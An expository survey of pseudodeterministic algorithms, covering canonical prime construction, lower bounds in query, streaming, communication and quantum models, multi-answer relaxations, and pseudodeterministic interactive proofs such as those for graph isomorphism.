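The number of steps hardly matters in itself, because polynomial time is relative to the length of the prime. Suppose that n₀ = 64, that each length is the square of the previous one, and that building and searching each list always takes 2^64 steps. As long as every list contains a prime, the search becomes cheaper relative to the length n:

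| Length of the prime in bits | Steps to search all numbers | Steps to search the list | Steps as a power of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2^64 | 2^64 | n^10.7 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^64 | n^5.3 |
| about 17 million | 2^(17 million) | 2^64 | n^2.7 |
| about 280 trillion | 2^(280 trillion) | 2^64 | n^1.3 |

In the actual construction, the number of steps also grows each time, from T to at most T^α for some constant α. Chen and colleagues therefore choose β = 2α in their outline of the proof. Each repetition multiplies the logarithm of the length by 2α and the logarithm of the number of steps by at most α, so the exponent in the last column still halves. After about log n₀ repetitions, the exponent is below a fixed constant, and searching the list takes polynomial time.

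The algorithm must therefore succeed for at least one length in the chain. The first list consists of all n₀-bit numbers, so it contains a prime. If the last list also contains one, a deterministic search finds it in polynomial time. Otherwise, some list with a prime comes just before a list without one, and reconstruction finds the first prime on the earlier list. The algorithm doesn't need to locate this pair. At each length in the chain, it runs reconstruction (or the direct search, if the length is the last one), tests whether the result is prime, and returns ⊥ if it is not.

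With the generator that Chen and Tell originally used, the lists in this outline are too long when M is much smaller than T, and the whole method takes slightly more than polynomial time. A generator by Shaltiel and Umans gives shorter lists, but its reconstruction can look up a value only by its position in a certain ordering. Finding the position means computing a discrete logarithm, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Chen and colleagues solve this by combining the list with the output of a second generator, which looks random as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute. If the primality test rejects every string on the combined list, it breaks the second generator as well as the first. Breaking the second generator gives a way to compute the discrete logarithms that reconstruction needs.

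### What else the argument covers

The argument uses only two facts about primes, so Chen and colleagues state their theorem for any set of strings with these properties:

- Density: for some constant ρ and every length n, at least a fraction 1/n^ρ of all n-bit strings belong to the set.
- Testability: a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm decides whether a string belongs to the set.

Density ensures that random strings often pass the test, so a list in which no string passes is clearly not random. Mersenne primes, which are one less than a power of 2, are not dense enough, since there is at most one of each length. Primes p for which 2p + 1 is also prime are plausibly dense enough, but nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many.

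Requiring testability excludes some very common objects. Tell gives the example of a string that lists all the values of a function that only large circuits can compute. Almost every string is of this kind, but no one knows an efficient way to check whether a given string is. Goldreich and Tell (2025), in *Complexity theoretic implications of pseudodeterministic algorithms for PPT-search problems*, warn that it is a mistake to think the 2023 algorithm also works when only a randomized algorithm can check the answers.

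Without a way to test whether an answer is correct, a canonical answer may be impossible to compute even when there are only three candidates. Goldreich and Tell construct a problem whose possible answers are 1, 2 and 3, exactly two of which are correct for each input, so a random guess is right with probability 2/3. To rule out pseudodeterministic algorithms, they assign infinitely many inputs to each randomized algorithm and, for each of those inputs, make the algorithm's usual answer the wrong one.

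In the 2023 construction, the lists depend on the code of the primality test, because each search in the chain includes that code. If we replace the test with another correct one, or just rewrite its code, the canonical prime may change, whereas the smallest prime of a given length stays the same. To get the same prime, two users must therefore agree on the exact code as well as the length. The test's author could also try many versions and keep one that leads to a convenient prime, so a user who distrusts whoever chooses the public parameters would want to know who wrote the test.

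### Infinitely many lengths, but which ones?

The theorem guarantees success for infinitely many lengths, but only one in each chain, and the proof does not identify which one. The chains are also extremely far apart, because if one starts at length n, the next starts at length 2^(2^n). If a chain could start at length 10, the next would start at a length that is a 309-digit number. The theorem therefore does not guarantee success for a user who wants a prime of 1,000 or 2,000 bits.

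Even at the other lengths, different runs of the algorithm almost never return different primes. For every n, there is one n-bit prime such that the algorithm returns either that prime or ⊥, except with probability at most 2^(−n). One user may therefore get a prime while another gets ⊥. For lengths outside the chains, the algorithm always returns ⊥.

The result also implies that infinitely many primes have very short descriptions. When the algorithm succeeds at length n, its text and the number n are enough to recover the prime, so the description takes log₂ n bits plus a constant. A typical n-bit prime has no description much shorter than n bits. Lu, Oliveira and Santhanam (2021) had already shown in *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* that infinitely many primes have efficient short descriptions, but those descriptions were longer.

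When Chen and colleagues published their result, finding even a subexponential-time algorithm that works for all lengths was an open problem. In the fall of 2025, Tell called their algorithm "arguably the best algorithm that we know for finding a prime", since the alternatives either take exponential time or do not return a canonical answer.

### What a general result would imply

Goldreich and Tell explain why it may be hard to go further. They consider all search problems for which randomized algorithms can both find answers and evaluate their quality in polynomial time. They prove that all these problems have pseudodeterministic polynomial-time algorithms if and only if every promise problem that randomized algorithms can solve has an extension in BPP. Such an extension also assigns yes or no to each input outside the promise, and a randomized algorithm can still answer correctly on every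 input.

The problem of estimating what fraction of inputs a given logical circuit accepts captures the difficulty. Sampling gives a good estimate, but it varies slightly from run to run. Rounding doesn't solve this, because the true fraction may lie right between two rounded values. Goldreich and Tell, building on work by Dixon, Pavan and Vinodchandran, show that a pseudodeterministic algorithm for this one problem would yield one for all the others.

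They also study problems like prime construction, where the input is only a length. A general solution for these problems exists if and only if some function is computable in randomized exponential time but hard to learn. Hard to learn means that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can query the function on n-bit inputs for 2^(εn) steps and then produce a circuit that is correct on 99% of those inputs. A random function is almost certainly hard to learn, and a randomized algorithm can check this by running the possible learners, so finding such a function is itself a search problem of this type. A general solution therefore picks one canonical answer for each length, and together these answers define one fixed function that is hard to learn. Conversely, a function that is hard to learn provides a list of strings that can replace random coins. We run the ordinary search algorithm with each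 string in turn and keep the lexicographically first correct answer.

Lu and colleagues had found earlier that a general solution for these problems would also prove a time hierarchy theorem for randomized algorithms, which means that they can answer more yes-or-no questions if they have more time. The corresponding theorem for deterministic algorithms dates from the 1960s. Its proof defines a new question by running each algorithm and reversing its answer, but a randomized algorithm that outputs yes on half of its runs has no definite answer to reverse. A canonical estimate of how often it outputs yes would provide a definite answer.

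Most theorists believe these consequences are true, so they are not evidence against a general result. However, proving a general result would also settle other questions that have been open for decades. Even extending the 2023 theorem to all lengths, for every dense and testable set, would imply a form of the time hierarchy in which one of the two kinds of algorithm may err only on one side.

According to Tell, an improved algorithm could return useless strings at most lengths and still have this consequence, as long as it returned the same string on almost every run and we could easily recognize the ranges that contain its successful lengths. The 2023 algorithm falls short because, at an unsuccessful length, it may return a prime on some runs and ⊥ on others. Chen and colleagues note that one extra bit per length, indicating whether the algorithm succeeds there, would remove this inconsistency.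 But nobody knows how to compute that bit efficiently.

All of this concerns methods that work for every dense and testable set. An algorithm that relied on special properties of primes would not, as far as anyone knows, have these consequences, and it might be easier to find.

### Irreducible polynomials

That approach has succeeded for irreducible polynomials, which are those that are not products of polynomials of lower degree. Over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime p, they play much the same role as primes do among whole numbers. Cryptography and error-correcting codes use them to build larger finite fields. About one in every d polynomials of degree d is irreducible, so, as with primes, random search is fast but returns a different answer on each run.

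The 2023 theorem covers irreducible polynomials for infinitely many degrees, but not necessarily all. *Pseudo-Deterministic Construction of Irreducible Polynomials over Finite Fields* (Rai, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every degree and every finite field. For degree 2 and a prime modulus, the algorithm needs only a canonical non-residue, which it finds by adapting a method from Gat and Goldwasser's paper. It starts at −1 and repeatedly takes the smaller square root until it reaches a number that has none. Modulo 73, this goes from −1 to 27 to 10, which has no square root, so the polynomial x² − 10 is irreducible.

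For higher degrees, Rai builds on a deterministic algorithm that Shoup published in 1988. It needs, for each prime r that divides d (other than p), a number without an r-th root in a suitable field. Rai's algorithm finds one in two steps:

1. It factors the polynomial x^(r−1) + ... + x + 1 and uses the lexicographically first factor to define the field.
2. It starts with a particular element of that field and repeatedly takes the lexicographically first r-th root, until it reaches an element that has none.

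Both steps use a randomized algorithm to factor polynomials. The random choices cannot affect the result, because a polynomial has only one set of irreducible factors and the algorithm always chooses from the complete set.

Shoup's own version factors without randomness, but its running time includes a factor of √p, which is about 2^500 for a 1000-bit p. Rai's algorithm replaces this factor with a power of log p, and takes about d⁴ log⁴ q steps for a field with q elements, ignoring smaller factors. Simple random search takes about d² log² q steps, so requiring a canonical polynomial roughly squares the running time. If Rai's algorithm fails to find the canonical polynomial, it reports failure, and the user can run it again.

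Shoup reduced the search for an irreducible polynomial to factoring other polynomials, which randomized algorithms can do efficiently and which has a unique result. Nobody has found a similar reduction for n-bit primes, though Rai suggests that number theory may yet provide one.

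## What does insisting on a single answer cost, and do a few answers cost less?

Nobody has proved that a canonical prime takes longer to find than an arbitrary one, because current methods can rarely show that a problem needs a lot of computing time. Theorists have proved such gaps in simpler measures, namely the number of input bits an algorithm reads, the memory it uses, or the amount two parties communicate.

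### Reading the input

In the query model, an algorithm's complexity is the number of input bits it reads. Gap Majority, the problem of telling many 1s from few, takes one query if any acceptable output will do. Göös and colleagues sketch a short proof that a canonical algorithm must read a constant fraction of the string. The canonical output is 0 for the all-0 string and 1 for every string with at least two thirds 1s. Among the strings with canonical output 0, one with the most 1s must therefore have more than a third 0s, and changing any of those 0s to a 1 changes the canonical output.

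The algorithm must return 0 with probability at least 2/3 before such a change and at most 1/3 after it. With the same coin tosses, it can behave differently only if it reads the changed bit. It must therefore read each of these 0s with probability at least 1/3, so it reads at least n/9 bits on average, or about 111,000 for a string of a million bits. The sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit changes that alter the output, and a canonical algorithm must always read at least a third as many bits on average.

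Finding a canonical answer can require many queries even when, unlike with a majority, a valid answer is easy to check. In Find1, the problem of naming a position that holds a 1 when at least half of the n bits are 1s, a single query checks an answer. Goldwasser, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Pseudo-Deterministic Query Complexity of NP Search Problems*, proved that finding a canonical answer still requires at least a constant times √n queries, while finding an arbitrary one takes O(1).

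Finding the leftmost 1 has sensitivity at least n/2, because if the string consists of n/2 0s followed by n/2 1s, changing any of the 0s changes the answer. Some other rule for choosing a position might be less sensitive, so the proof has to cover every possible rule.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore study a problem about logical formulas. Take a formula with n variables that no assignment satisfies, written as a list of clauses with a few variables each. The input is an assignment, and any clause that it violates is a correct answer. With enough random clauses, every assignment violates a constant fraction of them, so an algorithm can pick clauses at random and read their variables. This amounts to Find1 on a string with one bit per clause, where a 1 marks a violated clause. A cheap canonical algorithm for Find1 would thus give a cheap one for violated clauses, which they rule out in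 three steps:

1. Suppose a rule picks one violated clause for each assignment. For each clause, take a polynomial that is 1 if the rule picks the clause and 0 otherwise, and multiply it by another that is 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 otherwise. The rule always picks exactly one violated clause, so these products add up to 1 for every assignment.
2. Such a sum is an algebraic proof that the formula has no satisfying assignment. By earlier results, every proof of this kind for a random formula needs polynomials whose degree is proportional to n. At least one of the polynomials that describe the rule must therefore have such a high degree.
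3. Huang's sensitivity theorem shows that sensitivity is at least the square root of the degree. For some assignment, about √n single-variable changes therefore alter the choice of clause, and a canonical algorithm must read each of those variables with probability at least 1/3.

For a million bits, √n is a thousand. Finding a canonical answer to Find1 may require reading many more bits than that, since the known classical methods read a constant fraction of the string. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether every rule for choosing the answer has sensitivity proportional to n on some string with a constant fraction of 1s. If so, finding a canonical answer requires reading a number of bits proportional to n.

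These bounds concern the worst inputs. If the strings instead come from a known probability distribution, some position holds a 1 with probability at least 1/2, because at least half of the bits in every string are 1s. Among the strings that have a 0 there, some other position holds a 1 at least half of the time, and so on. The chance that 20 positions chosen this way all hold 0s is less than one in a million. A deterministic algorithm can find a 1 by reading these 20 positions and, if they are all 0s, the rest of the string. For million-bit strings, this takes at most about 21 queries on average.

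Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general version for algorithms that never err. For any fixed distribution of inputs, deterministic algorithms, randomized algorithms that give a canonical answer, and randomized algorithms that may give any valid answer need the same average number of queries, up to a factor of a power of log n. The guarantee is of little use against an adversary, who can put 0s in all 20 positions.

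### Counting with little memory

A streaming algorithm reads its input once, item by item, and the goal is to use as little memory as possible. The simplest task is to count the items. An exact counter for up to n items needs about log₂ n bits, or 40 for a trillion items. Morris's counter, from 1978, stores a much smaller number X, which grows like the logarithm of the count.

As *Optimal bounds for approximate counting* (2020) explains, each new item raises the stored number X by 1 with probability 1/(1 + a)^X, where a is a small constant. The estimate ((1 + a)^X − 1)/a is correct on average. With a = 0.02, its standard deviation is about 10% of the count. For a trillion items, X is typically about 1,200, which fits in 11 bits. The memory needed for n items grows as log log n.

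Two runs on the same stream usually end with different values of X. An exact count is canonical, but it takes about log n bits. In *Pseudo-deterministic Streaming* (2019), Goldwasser, Grossman, Mohanty and Woodruff asked whether O(log log n) bits are enough for a canonical estimate, and in early 2023 two groups independently showed that they are not.

In *Lower Bounds for Pseudo-Deterministic Counting in a Stream*, Braverman, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) proved a lower bound of Ω(√(log n / log log n)) bits of memory. They show that a canonical algorithm's memory contains too much information about the exact count. Suppose the algorithm only has to output 0 for streams of at most n items and 1 for streams of more than 2n. Alice feeds it s items and sends its memory to Bob. Bob can copy this memory, feed each copy a different number of further items, and see the canonical output for each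 total length.

If the canonical output changes from 0 to 1 at only one length, Bob can use binary search to find how many more items it takes to reach that length, and then calculate s. Since s can be any number from 0 to n, Alice's message must contain about log n bits. Sending the memory of about log log n independent runs is enough to make all of Bob's tests reliable, so each run must use at least about log n / log log n bits. But a canonical output could also switch back and forth many times between lengths n and 2n, which makes s harder to recover, so Braverman and colleagues could prove only a weaker bound for all cases.

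Grossman, Gupta and Sellke (2023) improved the bound to Ω(log n) in *Tight Space Lower Bound for Pseudo-Deterministic Approximate Counting*, which matches exact counting up to a constant factor. They illustrate the difficulty with a one-bit counter that distinguishes streams of at most N items from streams of at least 10N. It starts in state 1, and each item moves it permanently to state 2 with probability 1/(3N). It is still in state 1 with probability about 72% after N items and 4% after 10N, so the counter works. But after about 2.1N items the two states are equally likely, so the counter is not pseudodeterministic.

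In a canonical algorithm, the probability of each output must jump from at least 2/3 to at most 1/3, or the other way, between two consecutive lengths. An algorithm with b bits of memory has 2^b states. Grossman and colleagues show that if 2^b is far smaller than N, the algorithm behaves for long stretches like a clock chosen at random from a collection of clocks with different periods.

In the simplest case, the periods are different primes. The clocks then drift out of step, and the probability of each output, averaged over all the clocks, stays almost constant at most lengths in the stretch. But in some stretch the canonical output must be 1 at about half the lengths and 0 at the rest, which is a contradiction. Much of the proof deals with periods that have common factors.

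The hidden constant is very small. Even for algorithms that err at most once in 10,000 runs, the proof rules out only those with fewer than N^(1/34) states, which means those using less than one thirty-fourth of the bits of an exact counter. The theorem describes how memory must grow for very long streams, but it gives little information about a stream of a trillion items.

### Two parties who must agree on one answer

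Communication complexity is the number of bits that two parties must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input. In November 2025, Göös and colleagues announced a problem that ordinary randomized protocols can solve using O(log n) bits, but that requires n^c bits, for some constant c > 0, if the answer must be canonical.

The problem is Gap Majority on a string that neither Alice nor Bob can see alone. Each holds n blocks of about log n bits, and the i-th bit of the string is 1 if the number of positions where both of their i-th blocks have a 1 is odd. To get an ordinary answer, Alice sends Bob a randomly chosen block, and Bob computes the corresponding bit.

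The lower bound for queries does not automatically carry over to communication. Many pairs of inputs encode the same string, and a protocol could answer consistently on each pair but give different answers on two such pairs. Göös and colleagues therefore adapted an argument by Gavinsky, which starts from a large set of strings, at least half of which have canonical output 0. The argument repeatedly changes about √n random bits to 1s, too few for an efficient algorithm to detect, and narrows the set so that at least half of the remaining strings still have output 0. Eventually the strings contain so many 1s that the only correct output is 1, which is a contradiction.

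In *Pseudodeterminism and MA ≠ NP^BPP in Communication Complexity* (August 2026), Watson found a similar gap for a problem that randomized protocols can solve without ever giving a wrong answer. In the query version, one half of an n-bit string is all zeros and the other half contains at least n/3 ones. The task is to say which half contains the ones. An algorithm can read random positions until it finds a one, which takes a few tries and proves the answer is right.

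A canonical algorithm must also be consistent on strings that break this promise, where either answer is allowed. Suppose it reads at most n/20 bits and its canonical answer for the all-0 string is "right". If we change a random 0 in the left half to a 1, the algorithm reads the changed bit with probability below 1/3, so it still answers "right" with probability above 1/3. A canonical algorithm must give each answer with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, so the probability of "right" must still be at least 2/3. The same reasoning works for each further 1, until the left half contains n/3 of them. By then "left" is the only correct answer, but the algorithm still answers "right".

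An ordinary algorithm's output could become gradually less certain as the number of 1s increases. Watson encodes the string in blocks, much as Göös and colleagues do, and proves a lower bound of the same size for communication.

In communication, no comparable gap is known for problems whose answers the parties can check with little communication, as they can check a position in Find1. Another open case is when Alice and Bob each hold an n-bit string and must tell whether the strings differ in at least two thirds or at most one third of the positions. An ordinary answer takes O(1) bits of communication. Göös and colleagues conjecture that a canonical answer takes a constant times n bits, but the best proven lower bound is of order log log n.

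### Quantum queries

Quantum algorithms get their randomness from measurement, so their outputs can vary even if they toss no coins. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms*, from February 2026, presents a problem for which quantum algorithms can find a canonical answer far more efficiently than classical ones. The task is to estimate the number of 1s in an N-bit string to within N/10. The input also includes a function f that hides a secret string s. The function maps two different inputs to the same value exactly when they differ by s, and s, read as a number, is guaranteed to be within 0.09N of the true count.

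- An ordinary randomized algorithm ignores f and samples the string, which costs O(1) queries but gives varying estimates.
- A quantum algorithm finds s with Simon's method, a standard quantum procedure, in O(log N) queries. The secret is always the same, so it serves as the canonical estimate.
- A classical canonical algorithm needs Θ(√N) queries. Finding s takes about that many, and no other canonical estimate is substantially cheaper.

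Quantum queries do not always help. In another problem from the same paper, the N input bits encode a hidden string of m bits, for a constant m. Each hidden bit is the parity of N/m input bits, and any m-bit string except the hidden one is a correct answer. With m = 20, a random guess requires no queries and is wrong about one time in a million. To consistently return one correct answer for each input, an algorithm must learn something about at least one of the parities, which takes Ω(N) queries even on a quantum computer.

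This cost is possible because the answers are hard to check. When finding an arbitrary answer and checking it both take O(1) queries, a quantum algorithm can find a canonical answer in O(√N) queries. It fixes a list of deterministic algorithms, most of which succeed on any given input, and uses Grover's quantum search to find the first one that succeeds. For Find1, this is optimal up to a constant factor, because Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound also holds for quantum algorithms.

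For total problems, in which every input has a correct answer, canonical algorithms can use at most polynomially fewer queries than deterministic ones. If D(R) is the number of queries that a deterministic algorithm needs for a problem R, and psQ(R) is the number for a canonical quantum algorithm, then D(R) = Õ(psQ(R)⁵). A total problem that needs N deterministic queries therefore needs at least about N^(1/5) canonical quantum queries, ignoring logarithms. The corresponding bound for classical canonical algorithms, from the 2012 paper by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, has an exponent of four. Neither bound applies to the estimation problem with the secret string, because most inputs break its promise.

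### Allowing a few fixed answers

Many of these lower bounds depend on a point where the canonical answer has to change abruptly. Suppose we want to estimate the fraction of 1s in a very long string. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 73,000 random samples give an estimate within 0.01 of the true fraction, except about once in a million runs. We then round the estimate to the nearest tenth:

- If the true fraction is 0.62, the estimates lie between 0.61 and 0.63, and all of them round to 0.6.
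- If the true fraction is 0.651, the estimates lie between 0.641 and 0.661. Those below 0.65 round to 0.6 and the others to 0.7, so two runs may disagree.

More samples would help the algorithm settle on one value when the fraction is 0.651, but not when it is exactly 0.65. Whatever the fraction, the algorithm almost always returns one of at most two values, both within 0.06 of the true fraction. A canonical algorithm this accurate would also solve Gap Majority canonically, so it would have to read about 111 million bits on average from a string of a billion. If two outputs are allowed, reading 73,000 bits is enough.

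Goldreich (2025), in *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms*, turns this into a general definition. A randomized algorithm A is k-pseudodeterministic if every input x that has a correct answer also has a set C(x) of at most k correct answers such that

Pr[A(x) is in C(x)] ≥ (k + 1)/(k + 2).

This bound is the usual 2/3 for k = 1 and 3/4 for k = 2. It rises with k so that repetition can still separate right answers from wrong ones. With k = 2, some permitted answer appears with probability at least 3/8, while all outputs outside the set together have probability at most 1/4. An algorithm can therefore run A many times and return the most frequent output. The two probabilities get closer as k grows, and at k = 10 they are about 9.2% and 8.3%. The number of runs in Goldreich's error-reduction method grows as k⁶.

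If each of 20 estimates can round in two ways, there may be 2^20, or about a million, combinations of outputs. Goldreich reduces this to 21 by adding the same small random shift to all 20 estimates before rounding. For example, if two true fractions are 0.62 and 0.64, and the shift is between 0 and 0.05, then rounding to one decimal place takes 0.64 up to 0.7 once the shift reaches 0.01, and 0.62 once it reaches 0.03. The results can be (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.7) or (0.7, 0.7), but not (0.7, 0.6). Each estimate changes at most once as the shift increases, so t estimates have at most t + 1 combinations. With very accurate sampling, the shift is unlikely to land close to a point where a result changes.

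His composition theorem extends this to any problem that has a k-pseudodeterministic algorithm. Solving t instances takes a number of runs polynomial in t and k, and the combined output is one of at most t(k − 1) + 1 fixed lists, which is a single list when k = 1. The instances must be fixed in advance. If a similar theorem held when later instances depended on earlier answers, every search problem whose answers randomized algorithms can find and check in polynomial time would have an efficient algorithm that outputs one of polynomially many fixed answers.

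### Is one answer really harder than two?

In the query model, insisting on one answer can provably require more queries than allowing two, but whether a similar gap exists for polynomial-time algorithms is still open. The test case is again estimating the fraction of inputs that a logical circuit accepts, which sampling and rounding can do with two possible outputs.

Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudodeterminism*, show that a polynomial-time algorithm with one output would provide a canonical answer for every problem that has an efficient algorithm with polynomially many fixed answers. It would also settle an open question about circuits by showing that, for every constant c, some problem in MA can't be solved by circuits of size n^c. If randomness can be removed in polynomial time, as most theorists expect, producing one answer takes at most polynomially more time than producing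 two.

Dixon and colleagues also show that permitting one more answer can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. For every constant k, they construct a problem that algorithms choosing all their queries in advance can solve with O(1) queries when k + 1 answers are permitted, but that requires Ω(n) queries when only k are. The proof uses Sperner's lemma, a result about colored triangulations. In one dimension, the lemma reduces to the fact that a path from a 0 to a 1 must contain a step where the value changes, which also underlies the lower bound for Gap Majority. So no fixed number of permitted answers is enough to make every such problem solvable with O(1) queries. Permitting k answers also leaves an untrusted supplier up to log₂ k bits of choice.

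### Sharing the random offset

Two runs that shift their estimates by the same random amount before rounding will usually agree. This idea is common in replicable learning, where two runs of an algorithm that share their internal coin tosses but use fresh data from the same source must return the same output with high probability.

Suppose both runs add the same random offset, between 0 and 0.1, to their estimates and then round down to a multiple of 0.1. They disagree only if a multiple of 0.1 falls between the two shifted estimates. If each estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, they differ by at most 0.02, so the probability of disagreement is at most 20%. Reducing it to 2% requires estimates ten times as accurate, which take 100 times as many samples, or about 7.3 million.

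Goldreich describes a related method in which the first run passes a short string to later runs. If an algorithm has 2^ℓ permitted answers, a string of ℓ + 2 bits is enough to make later runs agree, however long the answers are. For example, 1,024 permitted answers require 12 bits. The string specifies a frequency threshold. Each later run executes the original algorithm many times and returns the lexicographically first answer that appears more often than the threshold. At least three quarters of the possible thresholds are far enough from every permitted answer's frequency for later runs to agree reliably, and the first run can test several before it picks one.

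Both methods require the runs to share information, whereas a pseudodeterministic algorithm gives the same answer to people who have never been in contact. The guarantee for a shared offset is also weaker. Most offsets work for any given input, but every offset fails on some inputs. With an offset of 0.02, a true fraction of 0.68 lands exactly on a boundary, and the answers on either side are about equally likely. If people publish one offset and use it for years, an adversary can look for such inputs.

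Someone also has to choose the offset. If the true fraction is 0.651, an offset of 0.02 gives the output 0.6 in almost every run, while 0.08 gives 0.7. A party that knows the approximate answer before choosing the offset can decide which output everyone gets, and all later runs will confirm it. To prevent this, the offset must come from a source that this party cannot influence, or be fixed before anyone knows the input.

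## How can a prover convince a verifier that an answer is the canonical one?

The prover has to show that the answer is correct and that no other correct answer comes before it under the rule that picks the canonical one. The verifier can often check correctness directly. The harder part is showing that no correct answer comes earlier, because this requires proving that something does not exist.

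### The definition

In their 2017 paper on pseudodeterministic proofs, Goldwasser and colleagues require a polynomial-time verifier V and a function s that gives a correct answer s(x) for every input x that has one. They set three conditions:

- Canonical completeness: if x has a correct answer, some prover makes V output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Canonical soundness: if x has a correct answer, then whatever the prover does, V outputs s(x) or ⊥ with probability at least 2/3.
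- Standard soundness: if x has no correct answer, then whatever the prover does, V outputs ⊥ with probability at least 2/3.

The probabilities are over V's coins. The function s depends only on the input, so the prover cannot influence it during the conversation.

Ordinary proofs lack canonical soundness. Suppose V wants a clique of 50 vertices in a graph, all joined to one another. The prover can send any such clique, and V checks that all 1,225 pairs are joined. If the graph has many cliques of this size, the prover chooses which one V gets. In a pseudodeterministic proof, V must reject all but one of them, even though all are correct. The prover can still make V reject by sending nonsense, which no protocol can prevent.

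Repetition makes errors rare, as it does for algorithms, if V outputs an answer only when more than half of the runs returned it.

László Babai proved that any interactive proof with a constant number of messages can be converted into one with two. According to *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025), certain unproved assumptions about circuit size would make AM equal to NP, so V would not need coins for yes-or-no questions. A canonical proof with a single message, checked without coins, allows no error and amounts to the single-valued nondeterminism that theorists studied in the 1990s.

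### Correct, and nothing earlier

If the number of messages may grow with the input, every NP search problem has a pseudodeterministic proof. For a formula with 100 variables, for example, the canonical answer can be the first satisfying assignment in dictionary order. The prover sends an assignment y, and the verifier checks that it satisfies the formula. The prover must then show that no earlier assignment satisfies the formula, and there may be nearly 2^100 earlier assignments.

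Goldwasser and colleagues point to the sum-check protocol, which settles such a claim one variable at a time. V turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 at every satisfying assignment before y and 0 at every other assignment. The prover claims that all these values add up to 0. The protocol then works as follows, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which it gets by summing over all values of the other variables.
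2. V checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. V replaces the first variable with a random number. The polynomial's value at that number becomes the new claim, and they go on to the next variable.

If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass V's check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the new claim is almost certainly false as well. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and V can evaluate the original polynomial itself and see that the claim is false.

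Adi Shamir's more general theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that any claim an algorithm can decide with polynomial memory has an interactive proof. This includes the claim that y is the first correct answer to an NP search problem. But the number of messages in Shamir's protocol grows with the size of the input, so Goldwasser and colleagues ask which hard problems have pseudodeterministic proofs with a constant number of messages.

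### Telling two graphs apart

Their main example is graph isomorphism. An isomorphism between two graphs is a renumbering of the vertices that turns the first graph into the second. Skresanov (2025), in *Reduction of the group isomorphism problem to the group automorphism problem*, describes deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic as one of the main candidates for a problem of intermediate difficulty, meaning one in NP that is neither in P nor among the hardest in NP. Two graphs can have many isomorphisms between them. If both have 20 vertices and every possible edge, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18.

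A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending an isomorphism. It can show that they are not isomorphic by passing a test that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991). The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by a coin toss, shuffles its vertex numbers at random, and sends the result to the prover, which must say which graph the verifier picked.

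If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell which one was shuffled, because the shuffled graph is isomorphic to only one of them. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. Bun (2023), in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, compares the test to a blind tasting of the Impossible Whopper, a meatless burger, and the beef version. Someone who claims to taste the difference can prove it this way without explaining what the difference is.

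The test was notable because nobody knew an efficient way to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic, and the problem is still not known to be in NP. V must keep its coin toss hidden, because a prover that saw it could pass every time.

### From any isomorphism to the first

The path 1–2–3 is isomorphic to the star with edges 1–2 and 1–3. Any isomorphism from the path to the star must send the path's middle vertex, 2, to the star's center, 1, but it can send the path's ends, 1 and 3, to the star's leaves, 2 and 3, in either order. Written as the images of vertices 1, 2 and 3, the two isomorphisms are (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2), and (2, 1, 3) is the lexicographically first.

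Goldwasser and colleagues give two protocols for this problem. In one, the prover sends an isomorphism and proves directly that none comes earlier. An earlier isomorphism would agree with it up to some vertex, then map the next vertex to a smaller number. For each such possibility, the verifier runs the hidden-choice test, keeping the vertices involved in place and shuffling only the others.

If the prover sends (2, 1, 3), it only has to rule out that the path's vertex 1 can go to the star's vertex 1. V puts one of these two vertices in position 1 and shuffles the rest of its graph. The path's vertex 1 has one neighbor and the star's has two, so the prover can always tell which graph V shuffled. If the prover sends (3, 1, 2), it must also rule out that the path's vertex 1 can go to the star's vertex 2. But both of these vertices are ends of a three-vertex path, so the two graphs look the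 same after shuffling. The prover has to guess, and after 20 repetitions V almost certainly rejects.

With n vertices, there are at most n(n − 1)/2 possibilities to rule out. For 100 vertices, that is 4,950 tests, or 99,000 shuffled graphs if V repeats each test 20 times. Having many tests does not help a dishonest prover. If it sends any isomorphism but the first, at least one test concerns an earlier isomorphism that does exist, and the prover can pass all 20 repetitions of that test only by luck. V can send all 99,000 graphs at once, so the protocol takes three messages. Since V makes each choice independently, the other graphs give the prover no information about V's choice for any given graph.

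In the other protocol, V does the choosing. It needs to know the automorphisms of the first graph, which are the renumberings that leave the graph unchanged. The path has two, namely the identity, which changes nothing, and the swap of vertices 1 and 3. V can combine any isomorphism it receives with each of them and keep the result that sends vertex 1 to the smallest number:

| Prover sends | Combined with the identity | Combined with the swap | V outputs |
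|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 3) |
| (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) |

The prover can still choose which isomorphism to send, but either choice leads to the same output. Unambiguous interactive proofs remove this choice.

For this to work, V must know that its list of automorphisms is complete. If the prover could hide the swap, V would have nothing to combine (3, 1, 2) with and would output it unchanged. So V again needs a proof of nonexistence, this time that there are no other automorphisms. For the path, the prover shows the swap, which sends vertex 1 to 3. It then uses hidden-choice tests to show that no automorphism sends vertex 1 to 2, and that none keeps vertex 1 in place while sending vertex 2 to 3. That leaves only the identity and the swap. For graphs in general, Goldwasser and colleagues use a method by Rudolf Mathon, which finds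 the automorphisms by deciding, for on the order of n⁴ pairs of graphs, whether the two are isomorphic. For each pair, the prover either sends an isomorphism or takes the hidden-choice test. It again does this for all pairs at once.

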